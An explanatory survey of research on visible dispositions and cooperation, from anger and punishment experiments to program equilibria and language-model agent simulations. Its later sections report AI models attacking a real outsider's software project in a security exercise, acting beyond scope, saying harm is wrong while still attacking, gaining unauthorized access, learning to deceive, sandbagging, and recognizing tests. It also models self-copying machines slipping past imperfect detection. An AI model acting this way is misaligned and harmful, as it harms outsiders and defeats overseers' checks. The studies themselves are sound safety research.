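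Past behavior predicts cooperation better than appearance does. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people online to guess the choices of 94 players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who saw photos or videos did no better than those who knew only each player's gender. Everyone became more accurate after learning what the players had done in the previous round.

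The results for photos resemble those of research on lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 24,483 judges, who correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 percent of the time. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies. In a more recent experiment, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, people without help were right 46 percent of the time, no different from chance. An algorithm was right 67 percent of the time, so there was information that people did not use, as with facial asymmetry.

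### Is this accurate enough for the models?

Suppose every proposer in the ultimatum game played in Tilburg offers €5 to people who look like rejecters and €2 to everyone else, and misreads either type with probability a. On average, a rejecter then earns 5(1 − a) euros, because she refuses €2. A responder who accepts everything earns 5a + 2(1 − a) euros. Rejecters earn more only if a is below three eighths, or 37.5 percent.

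The trust game sets a similar limit. Each defection lowers an avenger's payoff by 2 + v, including what she loses by punishing, and lowers a materialist's by 2. Ignoring trembles, Others' impressions therefore favor avengers only if

(2 + v)a < 2(1 − a), or a < 2/(4 + v).

With v = 2, Others must misread fewer than a third of Selves. With v = 0.6, barely enough to deter anyone when c is one half, the limit is 43 percent. The lasting equilibria that Friedman and Singh calculated had error rates of only 7 to 19 percent.

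To compare the experiments with these limits, we have to convert their results into the chance of misreading one person. Choosing between two faces is easier than judging one, so 54.8 percent correct in pairs corresponds to about 53 percent correct for a single face, if impressions are normally distributed.

| What people judged | Approximate chance of misreading one person |
|---|---|
| Who would reject a low offer, from photos | 47% |
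| The same, for the angriest rejecters | 42% |
| Who was lying | 46% |
| Who would cooperate, after talking (six studies pooled) | 40% |

All of these figures are above the 37.5 percent at which rejecters would break even. The 1993 study alone would imply about 30 percent. The pooled figure is the better guide, although it concerns cooperation rather than revenge. In the trust game, readings this inaccurate could support only mild avengers.

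A proposer who wants money would not change his offer because a responder looks like a rejecter. He gets €4 for certain if he makes the high offer, and €7 if he offers €2 and the responder accepts. The low offer is therefore better unless the chance of rejection exceeds about 43 percent. About 29 percent of Tilburg responders rejected it, and knowing that a responder looks like a rejecter raises the estimate only to about 32 percent.

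van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that even low observability can have large effects on which preferences survive, and cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in support. It depends on what the low accuracy consists of. In the trust game with v = 2, avengers who are already common can persist if Others recognize one Self in nineteen for certain. Observers could reach 55 percent by being certain about one pair in ten and guessing at the rest, which would probably be enough. But most observers' judgments were right for about 71 percent of the responders when they saw photos for five seconds. This suggests that they had a weak hint about many people instead of certainty about a few, and as Pardo showed, frequent signals do little when each is nearly uninformative.

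### Giving way to anger

People respond to anger when it is displayed. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), by Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, reported the experiment described at the start, in which an angry face raised offers only when the demand was for 70 percent. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, Reed attributes the effect to faces being harder to control than words.

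Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, analysed 67 papers covering 15,462 people and found that anger also draws larger concessions in negotiation. After they corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so a typical person facing anger makes larger concessions than about 60 percent of people who don't face it. But anger made people less helpful, an effect about twice as large, and lowered their opinion of the angry person. Being disliked would matter more where people can choose their partners.

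At least one direct replication reproduced the basic result and found a medium-sized effect, according to *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Researchers know less about when anger backfires. FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* lists two failed replications and one with mixed results for a prominent study of that question.

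In many of these experiments, a computer or an actor supplies the anger, but experiments with faked anger are more informative about mimics. Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes one in which participants watched a video of a negotiator making the same offer in one of three ways. He was either neutral, really angry after recalling something that had made him angry, or putting on an angry face while feeling nothing. Compared with people who saw the neutral video, those who saw real anger demanded less and those who saw faked anger demanded more. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) found that faking anger also raised demands in a face-to-face negotiation, and attributes the effect to lost trust.

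These results support Frank more than the photographs do. The faker did worse than if he had shown no anger, so poor mimicry of anger carries a penalty that the trust game leaves out. But the actress in Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's experiment was also performing, and proposers believed her, so a skilled mimic can evidently succeed. Not everyone penalizes an unskilled mimic, either. In a laboratory negotiation run by Hideg et al. (2017), faked anger drew higher demands only from people who were uncomfortable with inconsistency.

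Faked anger may also cause harm later, which an experiment that ends with the offer cannot detect. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faked anger brought little immediate benefit but made the other side truly angry, reduced trust on both sides and left the faker at a lasting disadvantage.

People might concede to anger because they believe the threat, because they feel guilty, or because they want an unpleasant conversation to end. Only the first reason appears in the models. A trial registered in December 2025, *Opening the black box of emotion expression* (2025), is designed to measure how anger changes the other side's beliefs, attitudes and tastes.

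### What punishers earn

Larger concessions do not guarantee that the angry party ends up with more. In *Tactical anger in negotiation* (2022), pairs of people negotiated freely, without a script or a computer. Those who expressed anger damaged trust, hurt the deal's implementation, and ended up with less. But expressing anger is different from punishing, and experiments that let people pay to harm each other measure the punisher's earnings more directly.

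In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of the main treatments, a player could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 unit to take 4 from the other. After each round, the game had a three-quarters chance of continuing. The option to punish increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, and the players who earned most tended to punish least. They usually responded to defection by defecting.

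The payoffs made it hard for punishers to gain. Against a defector, a player who punished earned 2 less in that round than one who defected back. Mutual cooperation gained each player 1 more per round than mutual defection in one version of the game and 2 more in the other, and on average three rounds remained. Punishing was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of restoring lasting cooperation by at least about 67 percentage points in the first version, or 33 in the second, compared with defecting.

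Some of the correlation may reflect bad luck, since players who met more defectors had more occasion to punish and would have earned less anyway. More importantly, players did not know how a new partner had treated anyone else. They could learn that a partner was vengeful only after wronging her, which was too late to deter the first defection. The models also predict that avengers earn less when their vengefulness is hidden. The result is strong evidence that punishing is often a poor way to respond to a defector, but it doesn't test the advantage of being known to punish.

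*Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2013) tested whether punishers gain when others know they have punished. Participants in a helping game could learn whether someone had punished people who refused to help. Punishers received help more often, which fully made up for what they had spent on punishing. When the researchers removed the information about past punishment, the benefits disappeared. The models predict this pattern, but participants saw a record of punishment and did not have to judge anyone's character from a face.

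Punishment also looks better in longer games. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared groups that contributed to a common fund for 10 rounds with groups that did so for 50. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. Once people believe the threat of punishment, punishers seldom have to carry it out, so the early losses are spread over many rounds with little punishment. But a group can gain from having punishers while each punisher earns less than the other members, as with the enforcers of a shared fishery.

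All these benefits depend on punishers targeting the right people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same common-fund experiment in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants punished almost only low contributors. In others, they punished high contributors just as much, and the chance to punish did not increase cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak rule of law, where one would also expect honor cultures. Some of it may have been revenge by people who had been punished for contributing too little.

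The models leave out the problem of cooperators being punished, because the vengeful type in the trust game never harms them. If Self inflicts a harm of 4, she deters Other only if her chance of punishing him is more than 25 percentage points higher when he defects than when he cooperates.

### What short anonymous games leave out

Most of these experiments involve strangers, small sums and an hour or less of contact. Acquaintances usually know more about each other's tempers, and the improvement that Schniter and Shields found after a single round suggests that such knowledge could be valuable. A provocation worth €2 may also be too mild to reveal differences in temper that would be obvious in a dispute over land or a theft.

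The few data on how well acquaintances predict each other's behavior are inconclusive. Sparks and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the acquainted participants predicted each other perfectly. In one of their own studies, acquainted participants were right 70 percent of the time, slightly below the 74.5 percent expected by chance. Both samples were tiny, and participants predicted cooperation rather than responses to low offers. A better test would have friends, neighbors and strangers predict who would reject a low offer.

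Laboratory sessions are also too short for selection to act, and very small advantages could matter over generations. Under the replicator dynamics, a type that earns 1 percent more than its rival grows from 1 percent of the population to half in about 460 generations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people of each type to detect that difference reliably in an experiment where the standard deviation of earnings is half the mean.

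## Theory of artificial agents that can read one another's rules

People misread strangers' faces so often that a visible temper protects only mild avengers. Software might do better, because a program can be shown to the other side before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The file can be the actual rule that decides what its owner does, rather than a sign that a mimic could fake, such as an angry face.

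### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz considers two people who each submit a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both people submit this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs instead of actions. The threat to defect is believable because the program, unlike Self in the trust game, cannot reconsider it later.

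For games with more players or actions, the program contains a target strategy for every player and a punishment for any player whose file differs. The punishment holds her to her minmax payoff, the most she can guarantee herself against hostile opponents. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give all players at least their minmax payoff. Readable rules therefore make cooperation possible but do not ensure that it is fair. In the trust game, the programs can sustain an outcome in which both sides get 1, but also one in which Other cooperates only 60 percent of the time, so that Self gets 0.2 and Other gets 1.4.

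Much like Herold and Kuzmics' fully discriminating type, the matching rule also punishes strangers who would have cooperated, even if their rule differs only trivially in wording. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities could write slightly different versions of the rule and end up defecting against each other.

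### Programs that predict each other

A more robust program responds to what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. One version searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs. If a proof that they cooperate existed, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement "they cooperate" is true if it is provable. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this much can also prove the statement itself, so the proof each copy needs does exist.

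Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, so Cooper and colleagues instead study programs that simulate their opponents. They start from a program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The simulated opponent may run a simulation of its own, but eventually one of the programs cooperates outright and the chain ends, so two copies always cooperate. If Oesterheld's program cooperates outright one time in twenty, a program that always defects earns 1.2 on average against it, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

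With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program pick a round at random and then simulate all the players in earlier rounds only. In effect, the programs play a simulated repeated game before acting once in the real one.

Agents that can read one another's rules can punish the right player. In one example, two players each choose between giving everyone 3 and taking 8 for themselves, and a third can move 3 from one of them to the other. A lone defector gains 5. She loses 3 if the third player punishes her and another 3 if the other player stops cooperating, so only both penalties together deter her. The third player also has to know who defected first, because punishing the wrong player would give the 3 to the culprit.

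If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs above everyone's minmax. Without one, they can sustain fewer outcomes, and the number of times a program simulates its opponent can matter. Cooper and colleagues use a trust game in which $3 becomes $6 when the sender hands it over. A fair partner returns $4, and a greedy one keeps all $6. Suppose the sender simulates her partner once and sends the money if the simulated partner is fair. A partner who is greedy a quarter of the time then earns $2.25 on average, more than the $2 he would get by always being fair. If she simulates him twice and requires fairness both times, that partner earns only about $1.69, and he does best by always being fair.

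### Seeing only part of the rule

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that get only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, single programs can sustain only the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, however much else the players can see.

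They also simulated replicator dynamics with eight programs in a similar Prisoner's Dilemma. Every population they tried ended up cooperating under full transparency. With partial transparency, the result depended on how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity, but every simulated population cooperated if signals removed 48 percent. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

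The single sharp threshold depends on an unsettled question about the length of proofs, although cooperation at high transparency does not. The analysis also covers only eight programs, none of which defects just often enough to exploit a tolerant opponent. When any preference can arise, by contrast, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable if observability is less than perfect.

### A visible AI that can only cooperate

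In Ao and Wu's model, people choose between an AI that leaves them free to cooperate or defect and a "moral" AI that can only cooperate. Everyone sees which AI a partner uses, but not the partner's preferences. Materialists always choose the free AI and defect. When both sides cooperate, conditional cooperators get a bonus of 3 in satisfaction but not in material payoff, so with the payoffs above they value mutual cooperation at 6. Without the moral AI, they cooperate only if they expect at least half of their partners to do so.

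Suppose nobody has adopted the moral AI and everyone defects. A conditional cooperator who adopts it prompts other conditional cooperators to cooperate with her, which raises her utility from 1 to 6. Against a materialist, it falls from 1 to 0. If a share x of the population are conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile when

5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6.

The moral AI can therefore produce cooperation at shares between one sixth and one half, where there would otherwise be none. Not every conditional cooperator adopts it, because she gains nothing from it against partners who already have. The material payoffs show who benefits:

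| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Conditional cooperator earns | Materialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Materialists earn more because they get 5 from every user of the moral AI. The share of conditional cooperators, whose preferences create the demand for the moral AI, falls toward one sixth, and adoption falls to zero. Without the moral AI, a population that started with 40 percent conditional cooperators would have stayed there, since everyone would have defected and earned 1.

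Ao and Wu then vary the model's assumptions. If partners can identify someone's AI only 80 percent of the time, the moral AI is less useful and people abandon it sooner, when conditional cooperators have fallen to about 21 percent. Poorer visibility therefore preserves more conditional cooperators. If the moral AI's constraint fails one time in ten, partners still trust it and its users sometimes get to defect, so it remains attractive for longer, until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5 percent.

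A right to refuse a partner can stop the decline of conditional cooperators. In one equilibrium, both they and materialists use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't, so everyone earns 3 and selection favors neither type. But materialists still earn more in some other equilibria, and conditional cooperators don't earn more in any.

### A visible promise and a visible threat

The moral AI fails because it makes a promise without a threat. Ao and Wu do not model an AI that retaliates, so the comparison here is an inference from their payoffs and the logic of the trust game. Suppose a second AI also cooperates, but then takes 3 from any partner who defected, at a loss of 1.5 to its user. A materialist with a free AI who meets each kind faces these payoffs:

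| Visible AI | Materialist earns by cooperating | Materialist earns by defecting | The AI's user earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only cooperate | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperates, then punishes defection | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The first user of the punishing AI in a population of materialists would earn 3, while the others would earn 1 from each other. Even materialists would want it, so its spread would not depend on anyone's moral preferences. The punishing AI would probably not take over completely. If people who mean to cooperate defect by accident one time in twenty, users of the free AI avoid the loss from punishing. They would settle at about 4 percent of the population, because above that share they would meet and defect against each other too often.

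Duclaux and colleagues' simulations point to the same conclusion, though they include no punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff. Several kinds of defectors can invade a population of programs that always cooperate, but no program on the list outperforms the one that requires proof of cooperation. An agent that can read its partner first gives up less by threatening to withhold cooperation than by threatening revenge. Readiness to retaliate matters more when the agent must act before it knows what its partner will do, or cannot walk away.

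*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) models AI agents that interact with a human population. It finds that helping everyone can produce more cooperation than helping only cooperators when people are slow to copy successful behavior, but produces less when they copy it quickly.

A visible threat can also support extortion, as when a responder in the ultimatum game threatens to reject any offer that gives it less than most of the money. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues in which the ability to simulate another player sometimes reduces welfare by making new threats possible.

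### Selection among imperfectly transparent machines

People choose the AI in Ao and Wu's model, whereas in Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI runs machines that copy themselves. Each machine first makes up to h copies of itself, then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods. A mutant with a higher h makes more copies and fewer goods.

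If buyers can see h exactly, the efficient outcome can be stable. Buyers pay nothing for machines with h above 1, so firms have no reason to give such machines the electricity to make extra copies. If buyers cannot see h at all, mutants get the same electricity as everyone else and spread.

In between, buyers see the number of copies a machine made plus some random error of at most a. They can be sure that something is wrong only if the signal exceeds 1 + a. Even if they destroy all the copies whenever that happens, a mutant line grows by a factor of at least

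h × (the chance that the signal stays below 1 + a).

Suppose a = 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer toward that limit. A mutant with h = 1.05 is exposed about one time in eight, and buyers can eliminate it. A mutant with h = 1.01 is exposed only one time in 200, so its line grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that some small enough deviation always avoids elimination in this way. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

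The result establishes what is stable, but not how quickly mutants would spread. In this example, the mutants need about 470 generations to become ten times as common. If the signal were ten times as accurate, a mutant with a hundredth of the deviation would need about 46,000. The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant with h = 1.01 would be detected one time in twenty, and destroying its copies would be enough to stop it.

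The same weakness could affect agents that retaliate. A copy that punishes slightly less than the original would be hard to tell apart from it and would lose less whenever a partner defected by accident. In models of visible vengefulness, vengefulness also becomes milder as others perceive it more accurately, but the threat remains strong enough to deter.

### When an AI's rule counts as observed

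For a disposition to influence others as a visible temper does in the trust game, four conditions have to hold:

1. The counterpart sees the rule, not only the developer. Ao and Wu mention a protocol under which agents publish a card describing their provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify how they will behave. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system that puts a verifiable identity into the messages between agents, so that they can check each other.
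2. The rule shown is the one that runs. As *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains, a company may advertise one model and serve another. Secure hardware can help by issuing a signed record of which program produced an output, a method that *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) sets out. But *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers this typically infeasible for agents that rely on large commercial services, because the services would have to change their own systems.
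3. Nobody can swap the rule after inspection. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking an agent's model, tools and instructions just before it runs, but does not recheck other agents that the request reaches later. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent can pass a hardware check and still silently acquire new tools.
4. The counterpart can adjust its behavior. It must learn the rule before it acts, understand it and have another option. Retaliation cannot deter a program that always defects, and only adds to the losses on both sides.

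Checking which model is running does not reveal what it will do. A short program's threat may be written in a single line, but a neural network's disposition is spread over billions of numbers that a counterpart cannot read directly. The counterpart can test the model instead, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter opportunism only if the model cannot tell them from the real interaction.

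## Experiments with language-model agents and measurements of their dispositions

The agents in the theoretical models follow rules that can be written as a formula or a short program. An agent built on a language model can instead follow principles written in plain English, which other agents can read before deciding how to treat it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses such agents to study whether generosity toward humans can survive selection.

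### Farms that read each other's principles

In each run, language models manage 100 farms for 100 rounds. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. Each farm has a constitution, a list of up to ten written principles. A round goes as follows:

1. Each farm chooses one of two seeds to plant.
2. It meets a random partner, learns that partner's principles, and accepts or refuses a trade. Both must accept.
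3. It divides its beer between humans and its own expansion.
4. It revises its constitution.
5. Forty farms close and new ones replace them. A farm's chance of founding each new one is proportional to the beer it invested, and the new farm inherits its constitution.

Beer sent to humans doesn't help any farm, so selection favors farms that send less. Enforcers in a fishery have an easier task, because restraint there raises their own community's catch.

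In each revision, there is first a one-in-four chance that the language model rewrites one of the ten slots from scratch, using only the farm's latest round. The model then revises the whole list, with instructions to keep existing principles and add new facts, such as which seeds yield most. The constitution is the farm's only memory, so these facts compete for space with commitments to humans.

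Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs each. All of them tell farms to share beer with humans:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: trades with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer: refuses partners who don't commit to sharing at least 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
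| Norm enforcer: also refuses partners who don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer: relaxes these rules when farms in general share little | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers produced less than simple enforcers but sent humans a larger share, so humans got about as much beer from each. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans a quarter more beer. Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and in the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6 percent under the first three.

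Ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking. Pragmatic enforcers also did best in two single runs with another model, but the norm enforcers did worse than the simple ones in one of these runs.

Selection may not explain the whole decline. If each of the ten slots has a 2.5 percent chance of a random rewrite per round, about 92 percent of family lines would lose their original sharing principle within 100 rounds even if every farm grew equally fast. Chassang did not run a version without selection to measure this loss. The differences between the constitutions are better evidence of selection, because all four faced the same rewriting.

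### Why strict enforcement holds and then collapses

Simple enforcers are vulnerable to the same drift as enforcers in a fishery, because as long as everyone shares, a farm that drops its rule against selfish partners trades as well as before. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing to trade with any farm that drops the rule.

Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to humans, selfish farms send none, and the two never trade with each other. If a share u of farms are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.5(1 − u) on average and a selfish farm invests u. When 1 percent of farms are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.495 and a selfish farm invests 0.01, so the selfish farms die out. When more than one third are selfish, they invest more than enforcers and take over. Enforcers could then return only if they made up more than two thirds of the population.

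Because of this asymmetry, repeated mutation favors selfishness. By Chassang's formulas, a lone selfish farm among nine such enforcers has a 2.6 percent chance of eventually taking over, while a lone enforcer among nine selfish farms has a 0.005 percent chance. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, a population of ten therefore spends about 512 times as long selfish as enforcing. Each additional farm doubles that ratio. Chassang thinks even this estimate is too favorable to enforcers, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

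In a population of 100, a single mutant would almost never take over. Frequent rewriting therefore probably caused the rapid decline in the simulations, because it changes many farms at once and can raise the share of selfish farms above one third.

Pragmatic enforcers avoid the asymmetry by acting like selfish farms when they are in the minority. In the example, they would share only when they made up at least two thirds of the population. Chassang proves that if mutations are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic. But humans get nothing whenever the pragmatic share is below the threshold.

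### How refusing trade differs from revenge

Unlike an avenger, a norm enforcer acts before its partner has done anything. It refuses to trade because of the partner's principles, which makes it more like the fully discriminating type of Herold and Kuzmics. Chassang treats the agents as mechanical, so refusal works by keeping selfish farms from multiplying and does not have to deter anyone.

Like visible vengefulness, though, it depends on what others can see. According to Chassang's appendix, farms see an accurate summary of a partner's commitments to share and to screen its own partners. No treatment hides the principles or introduces errors, so the results don't show how accurate the information has to be. Chassang calls visibility a key assumption and notes that Anthropic publishes details of the constitution for its Claude models, but outsiders may find it hard to check that the constitution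 guides every decision.

### Language models that write and read programs

Programs are easier to check, but only for a partner that understands them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such programs. They gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 percent when every name was scrambled.

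This test measures how well models recognize a promise to cooperate, but not how well they recognize a threat to retaliate. A program that retaliates after every defection and one that never retaliates both cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, so the correct answer is the same for both. The threat can deter defection only if a partner can tell the two programs apart.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after reading the opponent's previous program. They told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents.

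Under replicator dynamics based on the average scores, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game where players can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's color, the plain score-maximizers displaced both other types. Readable code therefore did not reliably favor honesty, although the calculation covers only three types built on one language model.

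### Selection when partners cannot see

Deception did better when the other side could not check the facts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract, and the client sees only what they say about themselves. The agents then reflect on the outcome and revise their strategies. In the setting that allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent after revision, and it made more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but each agent revised its strategy only once and successful agents did not multiply. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that agents can learn to gain from deception.

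Agents can also become less cooperative without deceiving anyone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for selfish and public-spirited strategies and turned these into programs. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did poorly.

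The payoffs help explain why. In one of the games, a player gets 1 for keeping a unit and 2/n for contributing it, where n is the group size. Contributing therefore loses a player 0.5 per unit in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out defectors. Nor could they read one another's programs, although a developer could have read every program before using it.

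Results also vary between language models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the half of the agents that earned more survived each generation and advised their successors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Because Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in one direction, the 2026 study adds a comparison group without selection, a control that Chassang's simulations lack.

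### What a model says and what it does

The simplest way to learn about a language model's disposition is to ask it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' answers with their conduct. During a July 2026 security exercise at UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise.

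In a simulation, the researchers recreated the moment before the attack. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions, so predictions of its conduct based on its answers would usually have been wrong. An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

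Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. But among the runs in which a model attacked, only 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so a developer watching for such reasoning would have missed many of the attacks.

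### Tests and records of conduct

Researchers can watch what a model does instead of relying on its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six did so in 8 percent or fewer.

Low attack rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. Newer Anthropic models were also more likely to recognize that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

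*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage by four advanced models, but two of them frequently refused to do the tasks. A refusal does not show how the model would have behaved if it had taken part.

Records of real conduct avoid the problem of artificial settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. Such cases can be hard to find when they are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. A wider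 search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Auditing games offer a more direct measure of accuracy, because the organizers know which models have the trait that testers are looking for. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists one that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). If vengefulness were rare, even a high detection rate might not persuade Other to cooperate in the trust game. Suppose a method flags 90 percent of vengeful agents and 10 percent of the rest. If one agent in a hundred is vengeful, only about one flagged agent in twelve is vengeful. With v = 2 and c = 0.5, Other cooperates only if the chance that he faces a vengeful agent is at least one in four, so he would still defect against a flagged agent.

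The methods also differ in who can use them:

| Method | Who sees the result | How accurate it is | Whether it predicts real conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written principles | Trading partners | Exact by design in Chassang's simulations | Unknown outside the simulations |
| Reading a program | Both players | Up to 88% correct on one question about cooperation | Yes, if it is the program that runs |
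| Asking the model | Anyone with access to it | Mythos 5 often judged harm correctly | Often not, in six of seven models |
| Running simulated tests | Testers, and others if they publish | Attacks are easy to count, but the reasons for restraint are less clear | Uncertain, especially if the model recognizes the test |
| Searching records | Mainly the developer | One early scan missed a case | Shows past conduct, which may change |

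An agent meeting another for the first time may have only the other's identity card, which gives its provider and version but doesn't certify its behavior. If the agent also knew that version's test results, it could judge the stranger by its version, much as people in Friedman and Singh's account judge a stranger by her group. In UK AISI's simulated challenges, for example, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5. But such a group penalizes members who don't live up to its reputation, whereas two operators can give the same version different instructions and tools. The agent couldn't detect that difference from the version number.
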